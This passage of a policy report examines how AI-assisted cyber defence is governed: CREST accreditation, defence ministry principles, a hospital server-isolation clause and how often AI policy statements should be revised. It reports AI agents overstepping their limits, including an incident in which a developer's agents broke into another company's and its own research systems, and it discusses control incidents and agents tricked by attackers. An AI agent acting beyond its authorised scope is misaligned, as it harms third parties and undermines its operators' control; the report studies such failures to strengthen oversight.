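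Signing the charter, which CREST describes as voluntary, doesn't commit a firm to following its principles. According to the charter, signatories recognise the principles as a practical foundation for responsible use and help to shape trustworthy services. A hospital that sees the charter on a firm's website can tell that the firm approves of keeping records, but not whether it keeps them.

The accreditation that opened on 28 July goes much further. Simpson explains that CREST added Domain 7 on responsible AI use, which covers how a company governs and supervises AI in general, and Annex B, which covers AI in penetration tests, to its standards. More than 50 members had already begun the process. CREST's AI Working Group drafted the requirements, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the group will keep developing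 them. This makes the group a kind of standing review body. Nick Benson of CREST told the magazine that the accreditation falls under the organisation's existing complaints and discipline processes. If the agent strayed into the laboratory's computers, the hospital could complain to CREST and cite a written requirement.

The module is optional, however, and firms without it remain ordinary members. The firms most likely to lose control of an agent are probably the least likely to apply. Discipline also depends on someone noticing a breach, and a client may never learn that an agent went outside its scope unless the firm's own log records it. CREST could address both problems by making the module compulsory for members that use AI agents and having assessors inspect a sample of logs.

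In August, CREST added a separate accreditation for firms that test other organisations' AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that buyers had lacked a recognised way to judge these firms' expertise. CREST also plans AI requirements for incident response and security operations (monitoring a client's network around the clock). Until those exist, its service-specific AI requirements cover the people who test an organisation's defences but not those who run them.

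CREST calls its model self-regulation and hopes the charter will reduce the need for regulation and the burden of compliance. The argument has some force because practitioners know how agents fail, a membership body can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, and one international standard is cheaper for everyone than a different one in each country. Honest firms also have a commercial reason to want careless ones exposed, since a scandal at one testing company makes clients suspicious of all of them. Benson said he would welcome regulators endorsing the principles.

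The obvious objection is that CREST's members are writing their own rules. Jones credits the Abu Dhabi roundtable, made up of member companies and CREST staff, with proposing the nine principles. Simpson told firms that joining the first accredited cohort would give them a chance to shape how AI assurance develops. Such a firm could favour requirements it already meets, or oppose expensive ones such as keeping full logs for years. CREST reviewed existing frameworks and had its technical committee validate the principles, but neither step gives a vote to hospitals or to the patients whose records an agent might read. Outsiders can at least read the standards, which CREST emails to anyone who fills in a form. A stronger remedy would be to reserve places on the Working Group for clients and to publish the reasons whenever the group rejects a stricter requirement.

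### What the defence ministries add

The defence texts closely resemble one another. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) contains nearly the same five, under a separate obligation to obey the law. NATO's allies adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The UK ministry and NATO also set up expert panels to advise on such questions.

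All three sets apply to office software as well as weapons, and the Australian department lists protection from cyber threats among its intended uses of AI. The sets add several things that CREST's principles lack, including concern for people outside the contract. CREST's text is about clients, whereas the British policy covers everyone a system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action. The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires teams to identify all these people and assess the effect on each group. A security company that followed this rule while working for a hospital would have to consider patients as well as managers.

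The Australian policy also requires a named Accountable Officer for each AI system at each stage of its life. The department must document every handover, and nobody can pass accountability to the technology. This rule could make the officer a scapegoat for a system they never controlled. The British policy addresses this problem by advising officials not to accept responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that their control over it matches the risk. A duty engineer at a security company should have the same right to refuse.

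Under the British rulebook, if a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its operators must also withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, which leaves readers with much less to guess than other published texts do. However, the rulebook's cover note calls it an "aiming point", and teams that can't yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

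The texts are vague about how much human control is enough. The British phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean a person watching in real time or a person setting the system's limits beforehand. The Australian policy describes several control models, from direct supervision to machines working with machines, and leaves the choice to the Accountable Officer. The wording is broad because a payroll program and a missile defence system need different controls. But an outsider couldn't use it to show that a particular system had too little supervision.

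Australia's policy also does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's most important cyber defender, which handles signals intelligence and advises the country on cyber security. The agency has its own 2023 framework, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the ASD*. An intelligence agency has some reason to want separate rules, because much of its work is secret. A defence ministry's statement may therefore not govern the part of government that does most of the cyber defence, so it is useful to check whom the statement covers before reading its principles.

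### Where principles collide

None of these texts ranks its principles, although the principles often conflict. A full log of an agent's actions makes the agent easier to audit, but it will contain passwords and perhaps patient records, and the risk of theft grows the longer the firm keeps it. Explaining exactly how a detector works helps a client understand it, but would also help an intruder evade it. Operators who withdraw a misbehaving defence tool during an attack fulfil their duty to stop it, but leave the network exposed.

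The UK Ministry of Defence is more open than the other bodies about trade-offs. It accepts in its rulebook that teams will "almost always" have to balance principles, and that the right balance will differ from case to case. It also allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness, as long as a designated senior official ensures that the risks are identified and managed.

Under the rulebook, each team rates its project's ethical risk by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve it. Minor and moderate risks stay within the team's own part of the ministry, major ones go to a body such as the ministry's investment committee, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. This is sensible because it stops an engineer with a deadline from settling a serious conflict alone.

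The scheme has a weakness, because teams rate the risk that would remain if all their safeguards worked as intended. A team that is too confident in its safeguards will give itself a low rating and avoid the senior scrutiny that might have exposed the mistake. A security company that copied the scheme could ask someone outside the team to do the rating, or rate the risk with the most important safeguard switched off. Either way, the procedure only determines who decides. That is fine for a purchase that takes two years, but not for the conflicts in cyber defence that last ten minutes.

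### A worked case: isolating a hospital server

Suppose an AI tool detects signs of ransomware on a hospital server at night. It can isolate the server within seconds by cutting its network connections, but an engineer needs ten minutes to check whether the alarm is real. Waiting may let the attacker reach other machines, while isolating the server may interrupt patient care. The principle of human oversight is a reason to wait, but the principle of preventing harm could support either choice.

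A little arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *S* the harm from ten more minutes of spread, and *c* the harm from losing the server for ten minutes. Acting at once is better if

*p* × *S* > *c*.

Say that 80 of the tool's last 100 alarms were real, so *p* is 0.8, and that ten minutes of spread would cause 200 patient-hours of delay. The left side is then 160. A server that sends appointment letters causes almost no delay if it disappears for ten minutes, so the tool should isolate it immediately. A server that 300 patients depend on causes 50 patient-hours of delay, and the tool should still act. If only 20 of the 100 alarms had been real, the left side would fall to 40 and the tool should wait for the engineer. (If the alarm is real, repairs also start ten minutes sooner, so the formula leans slightly towards waiting.)

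The formula fails where the harm isn't delay. If the server carries allergy records, a nurse without them might give a patient the wrong drug. If it relays alarms from intensive care, someone could die within the ten minutes. Nobody should let a tool weigh that against patient-hours at three in the morning. Clinicians can decide beforehand which servers are in this position, and the security company can write their decision into its agreement with the hospital. The clause might read:

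1. The hospital's clinical safety officer puts every server on one of three lists (routine, care or critical) and checks the lists every six months and whenever a server's use changes. A server on no list counts as critical.
2. The tool isolates a routine server at once. The duty engineer confirms or reverses this within ten minutes.
3. On a care server, the tool at once blocks every connection except those that the list marks as necessary for treatment. The engineer decides about the rest within ten minutes.
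4. The tool never isolates a critical server. It alerts the engineer and the ward, and the engineer decides after speaking to the ward. If the engineer doesn't answer within ten minutes, the tool calls a named deputy, and the server stays connected.
5. The tool acts on no more than three servers in an hour without the engineer's approval.
6. The clinical safety officer answers for the lists. The security company's head of operations answers for keeping the tool within them and keeps a record of every action for two years.
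7. If more than half of the tool's isolations in a month are false alarms, it loses the power to act alone until the hospital has reviewed this clause.

The three-server limit exists because an attacker who knew about the tool could fake infections to make it shut the hospital down. But once a fast-moving real attack reaches the same limit, it will have ten minutes to spread. The hospital might reasonably choose a higher limit if the engineer usually answers quickly. It should also test the ten-minute figure, which may only hold during the day.

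For routine servers, people exercise control under the hospital clause when they write the lists, and again within ten minutes, when they review what the tool did. Some readers will object that no human is in control at the moment that matters. The UK Ministry of Defence faced the same question about ships, and argues in its policy that people can exercise rigorous control without supervising in real time. It gives the example of defences against hypersonic weapons, which may have to fire faster than a human can react. The hospital clause relies on the same idea, and the argument for it is stronger in one respect, because disconnecting a server, unlike firing a missile, can be undone.

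### Fixed limits and judgement

Decisions about isolating a server are well suited to judgement made in advance, because the right answer depends on the server. Some other matters are better settled by a fixed limit, especially where the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk and where a defender under attack is likely to judge badly.

Acting on systems without their owners' authorisation meets both conditions. The best argument against a fixed limit on it comes from autonomous testing. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), a blog post, criticises APTS, a standard for autonomous testing agents. APTS requires a scope that can't be changed even if the agent is compromised, but the most autonomous agents are also supposed to discover new targets and include them. According to the post, the standard never explains how an agent can do both. A long-forgotten server may well be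 the hospital's weakest point, and a test that skips it would make the hospital seem safer than it is.

The rule on permission should stay the same while the list of systems the agent may attack changes. The agent may look for forgotten servers and report them, but it may not attack one until a person has confirmed who owns it and obtained permission. This takes some hours. The decision is harder when an infected machine at a neighbouring clinic is attacking the hospital and its owner can't be reached. The hospital's tool might be able to repair the machine remotely, but it could also break it, and the tool has no information about what the clinic uses the machine for. The hospital can block the traffic at the edge of its own network and leave any intervention to an authority with the legal power to order one. A statement ought to admit that this limit will sometimes allow avoidable damage.

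Retaliation against an attacker's machines also needs a fixed limit. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over from other victims, and they could plant false evidence to provoke a strike on a chosen target. The case for allowing retaliation is strongest when speed matters. If a criminal has just copied 50,000 patient records to a server, a tool that broke in and deleted them within minutes might prevent their publication, whereas the police could take days. But the server might belong to another hospital, and the deletion may achieve nothing, since the criminal can make a second copy in seconds. The August open letter gives the job of imposing consequences on attackers to governments, which can investigate first and answer for mistakes. A company's limit should therefore bind the company and its tools, and leave open what a state may lawfully do.

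Whether a human must approve an AI system's action is a matter for judgement. Requiring approval for every action would give an attacker ten minutes on the server that sends appointment letters, without protecting any patient. Many people would still want that requirement as a fixed limit, and it would stop exceptions from multiplying, as they might if each review moved a few more servers to the routine list. How long to keep logs and how much to tell clients about a detector are also matters for judgement, because the right answer depends on the client and the threat.

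The UK Ministry of Defence makes the broadest argument against fixed limits. Its policy warns that limits set early risk being arbitrary and soon go out of date because the technology moves so quickly. This is a good reason not to ban particular techniques, but a much weaker argument against banning entry into other people's systems, because the reason for that ban doesn't depend on what the technology can do. The ministry does set one firm limit, ruling out weapons that choose and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, but how firm it is depends on how the ministry itself interprets "context-appropriate". A security company can do better by writing limits that an outsider can check. For example, an assessor can check the file to see whether a system's owner gave written permission before the agent touched it.

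## Theory and written rules: when and how to revise a statement

People have little reason to trust a statement that the organisation can rewrite at any time, but an organisation that can never rewrite its statement will end up following a ranking made for earlier attackers. Economists have studied this trade-off between commitment and flexibility since the 1970s, mostly in governments and savers. Their results suggest which parts of a statement should be easy to change, and in which direction.

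### Why people don't believe a promise that can change at will

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. People build anyway because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. The best policy before anyone builds is different from the best policy afterwards. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee called this the time consistency problem when it explained the economics award to Kydland and Prescott. A policy is time consistent if policymakers who work out the best policy again later arrive at the one they announced.

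Inflation is the best-known case. Let *u* be unemployment, *u\** its normal level, *π* inflation, and *πᵉ* the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Then

*u* = *u\** − *λ*(*π* − *πᵉ*),

where *λ* is a positive number. Once wages are fixed, the central bank can reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise above what people expected. But workers and firms know this and agree higher wages to begin with. Inflation then matches expectations, unemployment returns to *u\**, and the country has higher prices with nothing to show for them. A bank that could bind itself to low inflation would have the same unemployment and lower inflation.

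Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting goals. An AI developer could therefore face the problem even if its statement is sincere.

Suppose a firm manages security for small hospitals, and a developer promises it a year's access. The firm has to spend $300,000 on training first. It gains $1 million from a full year of access and nothing if it loses access early, so it will train its staff only if it thinks the developer is more than 30% likely to keep the promise. The developer earns $400,000 by keeping the promise, $500,000 by giving the firm's place to a bank halfway through, and $200,000 if the firm never signs up. Once the firm has trained its staff, the developer prefers the bank. The firm can work this out beforehand, so it doesn't sign up,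 and the developer earns $200,000. If the developer had bound itself to keep the promise, the firm would have signed up and the developer would have earned $400,000.

Reputation can solve the problem without any rule. A developer that expects to deal with hundreds of such firms for years won't cheat one of them for an extra $100,000. But reputation is weaker when the next few months matter far more than the following years, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do now. Reputation also works only if outsiders notice a broken promise, which is much easier if the developer published the promise's exact wording.

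### How much discretion to leave

Nobody can write a rule that covers every case in advance. Halac and Yared, who study limits on government borrowing, note that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how much discretion to allow. They study a saver who must decide now which choices to leave open. The saver expects to learn something important later, such as the cost of an illness, but also to be tempted to overspend.

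A simplified version shows the difficulty. A person has 100 to divide between spending *c* and saving *s*. Planning ahead, the person wants to maximise

*θ* ln *c* + ln *s*,

where *θ* is 1 in a normal month and 2 in an emergency. The best plan is to spend 50 in a normal month and 67 in an emergency. When the month comes, temptation halves the weight on saving, and the person wants to spend 67 in a normal month and 80 in an emergency. A friend who sees the person spend 67 therefore can't tell whether there is an emergency.

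Amador and colleagues find that the best solution always includes a minimum level of saving. In this example, if normal months and emergencies are equally likely, the best minimum is 40. The person then spends 60 whatever happens, which is too much in a normal month and too little in an emergency, but no other minimum does better on average.

A developer that wants customers is tempted to relax its checks on them, much as a saver is tempted to spend. Occasionally it has an excellent reason to, for instance when a hospital under attack needs a model that night. Outsiders often can't tell whether the developer has a good reason or is giving in to temptation. The theory suggests setting a minimum level of safeguards, like a minimum level of savings, and letting the developer choose freely above it.

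*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrected two of the 2006 results. It showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a deliberately wasteful cost attached to a choice, even for the saver whose need is greatest. In a statement of priorities, the equivalent might be a month's public notice before the organisation relaxes a safeguard. The delay is a real burden, but an organisation with a strong reason will accept it, while one that is merely tempted may not.

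A saver who gives in to temptation harms only themselves, but a developer who does so may harm hospitals that are not party to its statement, so the minimum for safeguards should probably be stricter than the model implies. The model assumes that the saver knows how strong the temptation will be, while a company writing its first statement can only guess.

### The asymmetric rule

Under the asymmetric rule, the people in charge may tighten a statement immediately, but may loosen it only after giving notice, publishing their reasons and getting a second approval from someone outside their own team.

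Suppose a developer wants to give 200 security firms a model that refuses fewer requests. It needs four weeks to find out whether criminals could get past the safeguards. If the safeguards are sound, the wait costs the firms' clients 40 days of disruption to hospital services that the model would have prevented. If they aren't, criminals will use the model to cause 1,000 days of disruption before anyone can stop them. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards are unsound. Releasing the model now is better than waiting only if

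1,000*p* < 40(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be below 1/26, or about 4%.

Now suppose the firms already have the model when someone raises a doubt about its safeguards. If the doubt is unfounded, suspending access for four weeks again does 40 days of harm, so the developer should suspend access if *p* is above 4%. The same threshold therefore sets a much higher burden of proof for loosening access than for tightening it. A 5% suspicion is enough to tighten access, but to loosen it the developer must be more than 96% sure the safeguards are sound. This asymmetry depends on the harm from an unsound release being large and hard to undo. If that harm were also only 40 days, the threshold would be 50% and the burden of proof would be the same in both directions.

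The second approval guards against biased estimates of *p*. Managers with 200 customers waiting may sincerely believe that the risk is 2% when it is 10%. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on those customers is less likely to make that mistake.

Some current advice already leans this way. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should build ways to block or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, but should start or resume a run only after a structured risk assessment has satisfied their leadership. The leadership, though, may be the group most eager to restart. OpenAI also advises moving gradually in the riskier direction, towards more automation. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after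 AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes it, organisations should begin with scans that change nothing and reviews of alerts, and only later allow a limited set of automatic actions.

Tighter rules don't always make AI-driven defence safer. The security firm that spent $300,000 on training is no better off losing its access to a false alarm than having that access given to a bank, and its hospitals are less well protected either way. Tightening rules quickly can therefore make a developer's promises unreliable again. The developer can reduce the damage by suspending only the accounts or functions in doubt, telling users in advance what could lead to a suspension, and letting emergency measures expire after 30 days unless the review body renews them.

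Expiry also keeps outdated restrictions from piling up, which is the main objection to the asymmetric rule. If a developer adds eight restrictions a year and removes two, it will have 18 more after three years, some of them for models that nobody uses any longer. Managers have little incentive to lift restrictions, because they take the blame if harm follows, whereas nobody traces a hospital's slow repairs to a restriction they left in place. OpenAI's April plan was partly a complaint about this kind of caution.

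A restriction with an expiry date could lapse while it is still necessary because the reviewers were busy, so expiry dates suit emergency measures best. For ordinary restrictions, the review body could examine the oldest at each meeting and ask management to justify them with figures, such as how many legitimate requests each one blocked in the last quarter. Fixed limits should have no expiry date.

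### Rules built to change

In a 2010 survey of US environmental, health and safety regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen called a more ambitious approach "planned adaptation". An agency that practises it commits in advance to revising a rule and arranges for the research that the revision will need. Many agencies revise rules after a disaster or a lawsuit, but the survey found only a handful of programmes that did both by design.

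Air quality is the standard example. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a thorough review of its standards for common pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. If the agency's proposal differs from that advice in an important respect, the agency has to explain why. In 1997 it set its first limits for fine particles, amid fierce argument about the evidence. Congress then funded research on the open questions, and the next review could draw on the results.

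The agency has often missed its deadlines. Its next decision on fine particles came in 2006, about four years late. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it was under a court-ordered deadline. The new limit was a tenth of the old one. Scientists had been publishing evidence of harm at lower levels for many years, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the whole delay.

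A review interval for a statement of priorities is weak unless missing it has consequences. Environmental groups could sue the EPA over missed reviews, but a water utility usually can't sue an AI company for failing to review its own statement. The company could instead set its own penalty, such as barring management from loosening the statement while a review is overdue. This would have no effect on a company that is happy with the current text, so the statement should also show on its first page when a review is overdue.

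The other lesson is to collect evidence before a review. If a security company expects to reconsider in six months whether hospitals or water utilities should come first, it should start recording now how quickly each group repairs serious flaws, so that its reviewers have more than opinions to discuss.

### How quickly a statement becomes stale

Five years is far too long for a ranking of who gets AI tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. The length of a task is the time that a human expert would need for it. If the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the length has grown by a factor of

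2^(*t*/*d*).

The estimate was made before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a trend like this can easily change, so the table also gives results for a faster and a slower doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (the February estimate) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
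| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

At the February rate, a statement reviewed yearly could, just before its review, apply to models that handle tasks nearly six times as long as those its writers had in mind. The uncertainty matters much less over short intervals, since task length could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in three months but 2.8 to 8 in a year.

The formula can also be rearranged to choose a review interval. An organisation that will accept growth by a factor of *k* between reviews should review every *d* × log₂ *k* months. With *k* = 2 and the February estimate, the interval is 4.7 months. If an organisation starts a review every six months and needs two more to publish the result, its old text can be eight months old when the new one appears, which allows growth by a factor of 3.3.

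These figures are a better measure of test performance than of danger. A model that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, since a real network may have defenders who notice and respond. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Tests scored by percentage have little room to measure further progress once models solve most of the tasks, and OpenAI's models had already solved 76% of one set of hacking exercises by November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

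Rankings go out of date faster than fixed limits, so a ranking of applicants might need a review every three months and the rest of the statement every year. The Federal Reserve reviews its monetary policy strategy about every five years, but its subject changes more slowly. If each quarterly review takes a month of the members' time, they will spend a third of the year on reviews. An organisation that keeps changing its ranking will also have the problem with broken promises that Kydland and Prescott described.

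### What laws and standards require

Several written rules already call for AI developers to review their policies. Most apply to safety frameworks or internal policies, and none of the four below requires a company to rank the defenders it will help. But they show which review duties legislators and standards bodies have found acceptable.

| Rule | Longest interval | What starts an earlier review | What happens to changes |
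|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 | One year | No list of triggers | The developer publishes a material change and its justification within 30 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety chapter (voluntary) | One year | Grounds to think the framework inadequate, including serious incidents and near misses | The developer records how and why the text changed, with a version number and date, and sends it to the EU's AI Office |
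| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | The organisation chooses | Need, as the organisation judges it | The organisation keeps internal records |
| Cloud Security Alliance, guidelines for model providers | One year | "Significant changes" | Senior managers, lawyers and compliance officers approve them |

The last row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which tell providers to review their audit policies "at least annually, or upon significant changes". Read strictly, the "or" would let a provider ignore a significant change as long as it held its yearly review, so "and" would be safer. The guidelines are clearer about outside assessments, which should also be done on demand after events such as a new model, a change in regulation or a security incident.

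Three of the four rules set a review interval of one year. That is a long time at the February rate, so most revisions would have to come from the triggers, which are mostly matters of judgement. The EU code has the best triggers because they cover near misses as well as actual damage. Its record of changes is also the closest of the four to what a review body would need, although the record goes to a regulator rather than to the hospitals affected.

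California's law gives the public more, since a developer must publicly justify a material change, though it may do so up to 30 days after making it. That delay suits an emergency restriction, but when a developer loosens a safeguard, people need to hear the reasons while they can still object. The law allows the same delay in both cases. Its approach may spread, since OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that the US government base a national framework on what state frontier safety laws have in common.

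The Hugging Face incident shows that a revision trigger can miss a serious event. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. A company that had used California's reporting threshold as its revision trigger would have had no duty to reconsider its statement after its own agents broke into another company.

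GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. A statement could borrow wording from the US agencies' October practices, which define a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. An action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. That distinction helps investigators work out why an agent misbehaved, but a revision trigger should cover both uninstructed actions and those caused by an attacker, because a defence tool that attackers can steer may be just as good a reason to change the statement.

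A company also has an interest in interpreting its triggers narrowly, so at least one should be outside its control. The Cipher Brief explains that a US executive order of 2 June directs the National Security Agency and CISA to set benchmarks for when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer could promise a review whenever the government puts one of its models in that class. The benchmarking is classified, so outsiders could see that a review had started but not examine the test results behind it.

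### A revision, step by step

The security company from the start of this report had to reconsider its ranking when a rival released an equally good model for free in March. Its revision might read as follows, with dates and figures added.

1. The trigger. The rival releases its model on 3 March. A named employee checks the list of triggers every week and calls the review body together within two working days. The employee doesn't need management's permission, since managers could otherwise postpone the meeting until the contracts were signed.
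2. The evidence. The body takes nine days to ask its clients whether they can run the free model. Of 30 hospitals, 24 can, but only two of 25 water utilities. An outside tester confirms that the model works as well as the rival claims. The body also writes down what it couldn't establish, such as whether criminals are already using the model.
3. The draft. The body writes the exact new sentence and prints it beside the old one. "Hospitals first, then water utilities, then banks" becomes "Water utilities first, then hospitals that can't run a model themselves, then all others."
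4. The dissent. One member objects that hospital engineers can run the model but have no time to act on what it finds. She predicts that hospitals will take longer to fix serious flaws by June. The body publishes her objection in her own words, and the June meeting can check whether she was right.
5. The decision. Management has ten working days to reply in writing. It accepts the new order but lets hospitals with signed contracts keep their places until September. The reply names the manager who decided.
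6. The list of changes. The company publishes the old and new wording, the reason, the dissent and management's reply. The new order takes effect 30 days later, because some hospitals have made plans that depend on the old one.
7. The next review. The company sets a date in June and begins to record how long each group takes to fix serious flaws.

The first five steps take under four weeks. In an emergency, the company could do the fifth step first, suspending access on the day of the trigger and gathering the evidence afterwards, but it could use this order only to tighten access. The 30-day notice is the slowest part, and some readers may think it too long for a water utility that needs help now. The company could use any spare capacity to help utilities immediately and give notice only before taking places away from hospitals.

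A small company that finds all this excessive could use one outside adviser instead of a committee and limit the evidence to a few phone calls. It should still include the list of changes, which takes perhaps an hour and is the only part that lets a client see what happened.

### OpenAI's April plan and its October blueprint

OpenAI followed its April action plan with a second text, the blueprint *Empowering cyber defenders*, on 21 October 2026. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own research systems, happened between the two. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models and was strengthening its safety requirements. An assumption behind the company's earlier precautions had turned out to be false, which is a clear reason to revise a text.

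OpenAI changed its practice before it published the new blueprint. By 18 August, according to Help Net Security, it was using models to search its own systems for routes an attacker might take, and it had begun to connect some alerts to limited automatic responses. People still made the high-impact decisions. The blueprint followed nine weeks later. Changing practice first is sensible after an accident, but in the meantime OpenAI's users had to work from a plan that was behind the company's own practice.

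The blueprint covers the danger from the models' own behaviour, which the April plan had largely left out. OpenAI now wants developers to apply lessons from incidents involving agents to alignment (making models act as their developers intend), monitoring, security and incident response.

The April plan consisted mainly of things that OpenAI would do itself or hoped to coordinate with others. In the blueprint, OpenAI also asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of the most advanced models, services that host models, organisations that offer them to the public, and users. These rules would bind OpenAI too, which weakens the cynical reading that it answered its own failure by asking for rules on everyone else. There is also a practical argument for the rules, because OpenAI's promises about its own models cannot control models released by other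 companies. Help Net Security reports that other companies had released models for anyone to download whose cyber capabilities OpenAI considered only a few months behind the best.

It is much harder to tell what OpenAI dropped. OpenAI describes the blueprint as "building on" the April plan, which leaves unclear whether finance still comes first among sectors and whether the company still wants a real-time hub for sharing threat information. The ranking seems to have changed, since the $1 billion subsidy programme begins with essential services instead of finance. OpenAI says it is starting "where the gap is greatest". With one line in a list of changes, OpenAI could have told banks whether this order also applies to access.

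It is also unclear who decided. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, signed the April plan. The introduction to the blueprint uses "we" for the company and names nobody. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council saw either text before publication, or whether anyone inside the company disagreed with either one.

Measured against the seven steps, the change had an obvious trigger and a fair amount of evidence. OpenAI investigated the incident itself, and GovAI says the voluntary outside investigations produced concrete lessons but were too narrow in scope. The change was weaker on the dissent, the decision-maker and the list of changes, partly because OpenAI wrote the blueprint as a proposal to governments and not as a second edition of the plan. That is a fair defence of the blueprint, but the April text remains in place with nothing to show which parts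 still apply.

In the blueprint, OpenAI argues that public policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with safeguards that everyone can agree on now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. It could apply the same principle to its own plan by adding a review date. New evidence will come from tests that OpenAI announced on 2 November, in which researchers from an outside security firm, Cathedral, will join the company's staff in using OpenAI's models to attack its defences. If the tests show that the defences are weaker than OpenAI believed in October, a plan with a trigger for such findings would come up for review straight away.

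## Case histories: central banking, gene research, nuclear power and spaceflight

Four US bodies have reviewed written policies or safety decisions for long enough to show how such reviews work over time. A Federal Reserve committee revises the organisation's public statement of its goals. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised on rules for gene research for more than forty years. Of the other two committees, one examines the safety of nuclear reactors and the other the safety of NASA's missions. Only the Federal Reserve's committee can make decisions for its organisation. The other three were set up to advise, although the gene research committee's approval was for a time necessary in practice.

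### The Federal Reserve's statement of goals

Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Since 2012, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the bank's main interest rate, has explained its interpretation of that instruction in the roughly one-page Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy. The first version introduced an explicit goal of 2% inflation and was meant to make policy more predictable, according to *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review of Its Monetary Policy* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025).

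The committee writes and reviews the statement itself, and can change it without any outside body's agreement. It reconsiders the text every January. From 2012 to 2018 it usually reaffirmed the existing wording, although in 2016 it made clear that persistent inflation below 2% would concern it as much as persistent inflation above 2%. In August 2020, at the end of its first full public review, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it would hold such a review roughly every five years.

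For the Federal Reserve's 2025 review of its monetary policy framework, the regional Reserve Banks held public events, called Fed Listens, where people described how monetary policy affected them. Academics presented research at a two-day conference in May. The Federal Open Market Committee discussed the framework at five consecutive meetings, with ten staff papers as background. One paper examined why the Fed's own economists had failed to forecast the size and persistence of post-pandemic inflation, and another compared similar reviews at foreign central banks. The committee published the papers as well as its conclusions.

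The bank took the 2% goal as given in both reviews and examined its strategy for reaching it. In the terms used for AI-driven defence, it treated the goal somewhat like a fixed limit. This made the reviews more manageable, and businesses knew which part of the text they could rely on, but it also excluded the most important number from discussion.

The two revisions moved in nearly opposite directions:

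| Subject | August 2020 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | Interest rates likely to hit their lower limit more often than in the past | "a broad range of economic conditions" |
| Inflation after a long spell below 2% | Aim moderately above 2% for some time, so that the average is 2% | Aim for 2%, without making up for the past |
| Employment | Reduce "shortfalls" from the maximum | Seek the highest level that is sustainable with stable prices |
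| Conflict between the goals | Weigh shortfalls in employment against inflation's distance from 2% | Take a "balanced approach" to departures from both goals |

The low interest rates of the 2010s prompted the 2020 changes. A central bank usually fights a recession by cutting its rate, but it can't cut much below zero. After 2008 the rate stayed near zero for seven years, while inflation often ran below 2%. If people came to expect very low inflation, borrowing would become more expensive in real terms just when the economy needed help. The committee hoped that a promise to make up for low inflation would keep expectations at 2%.

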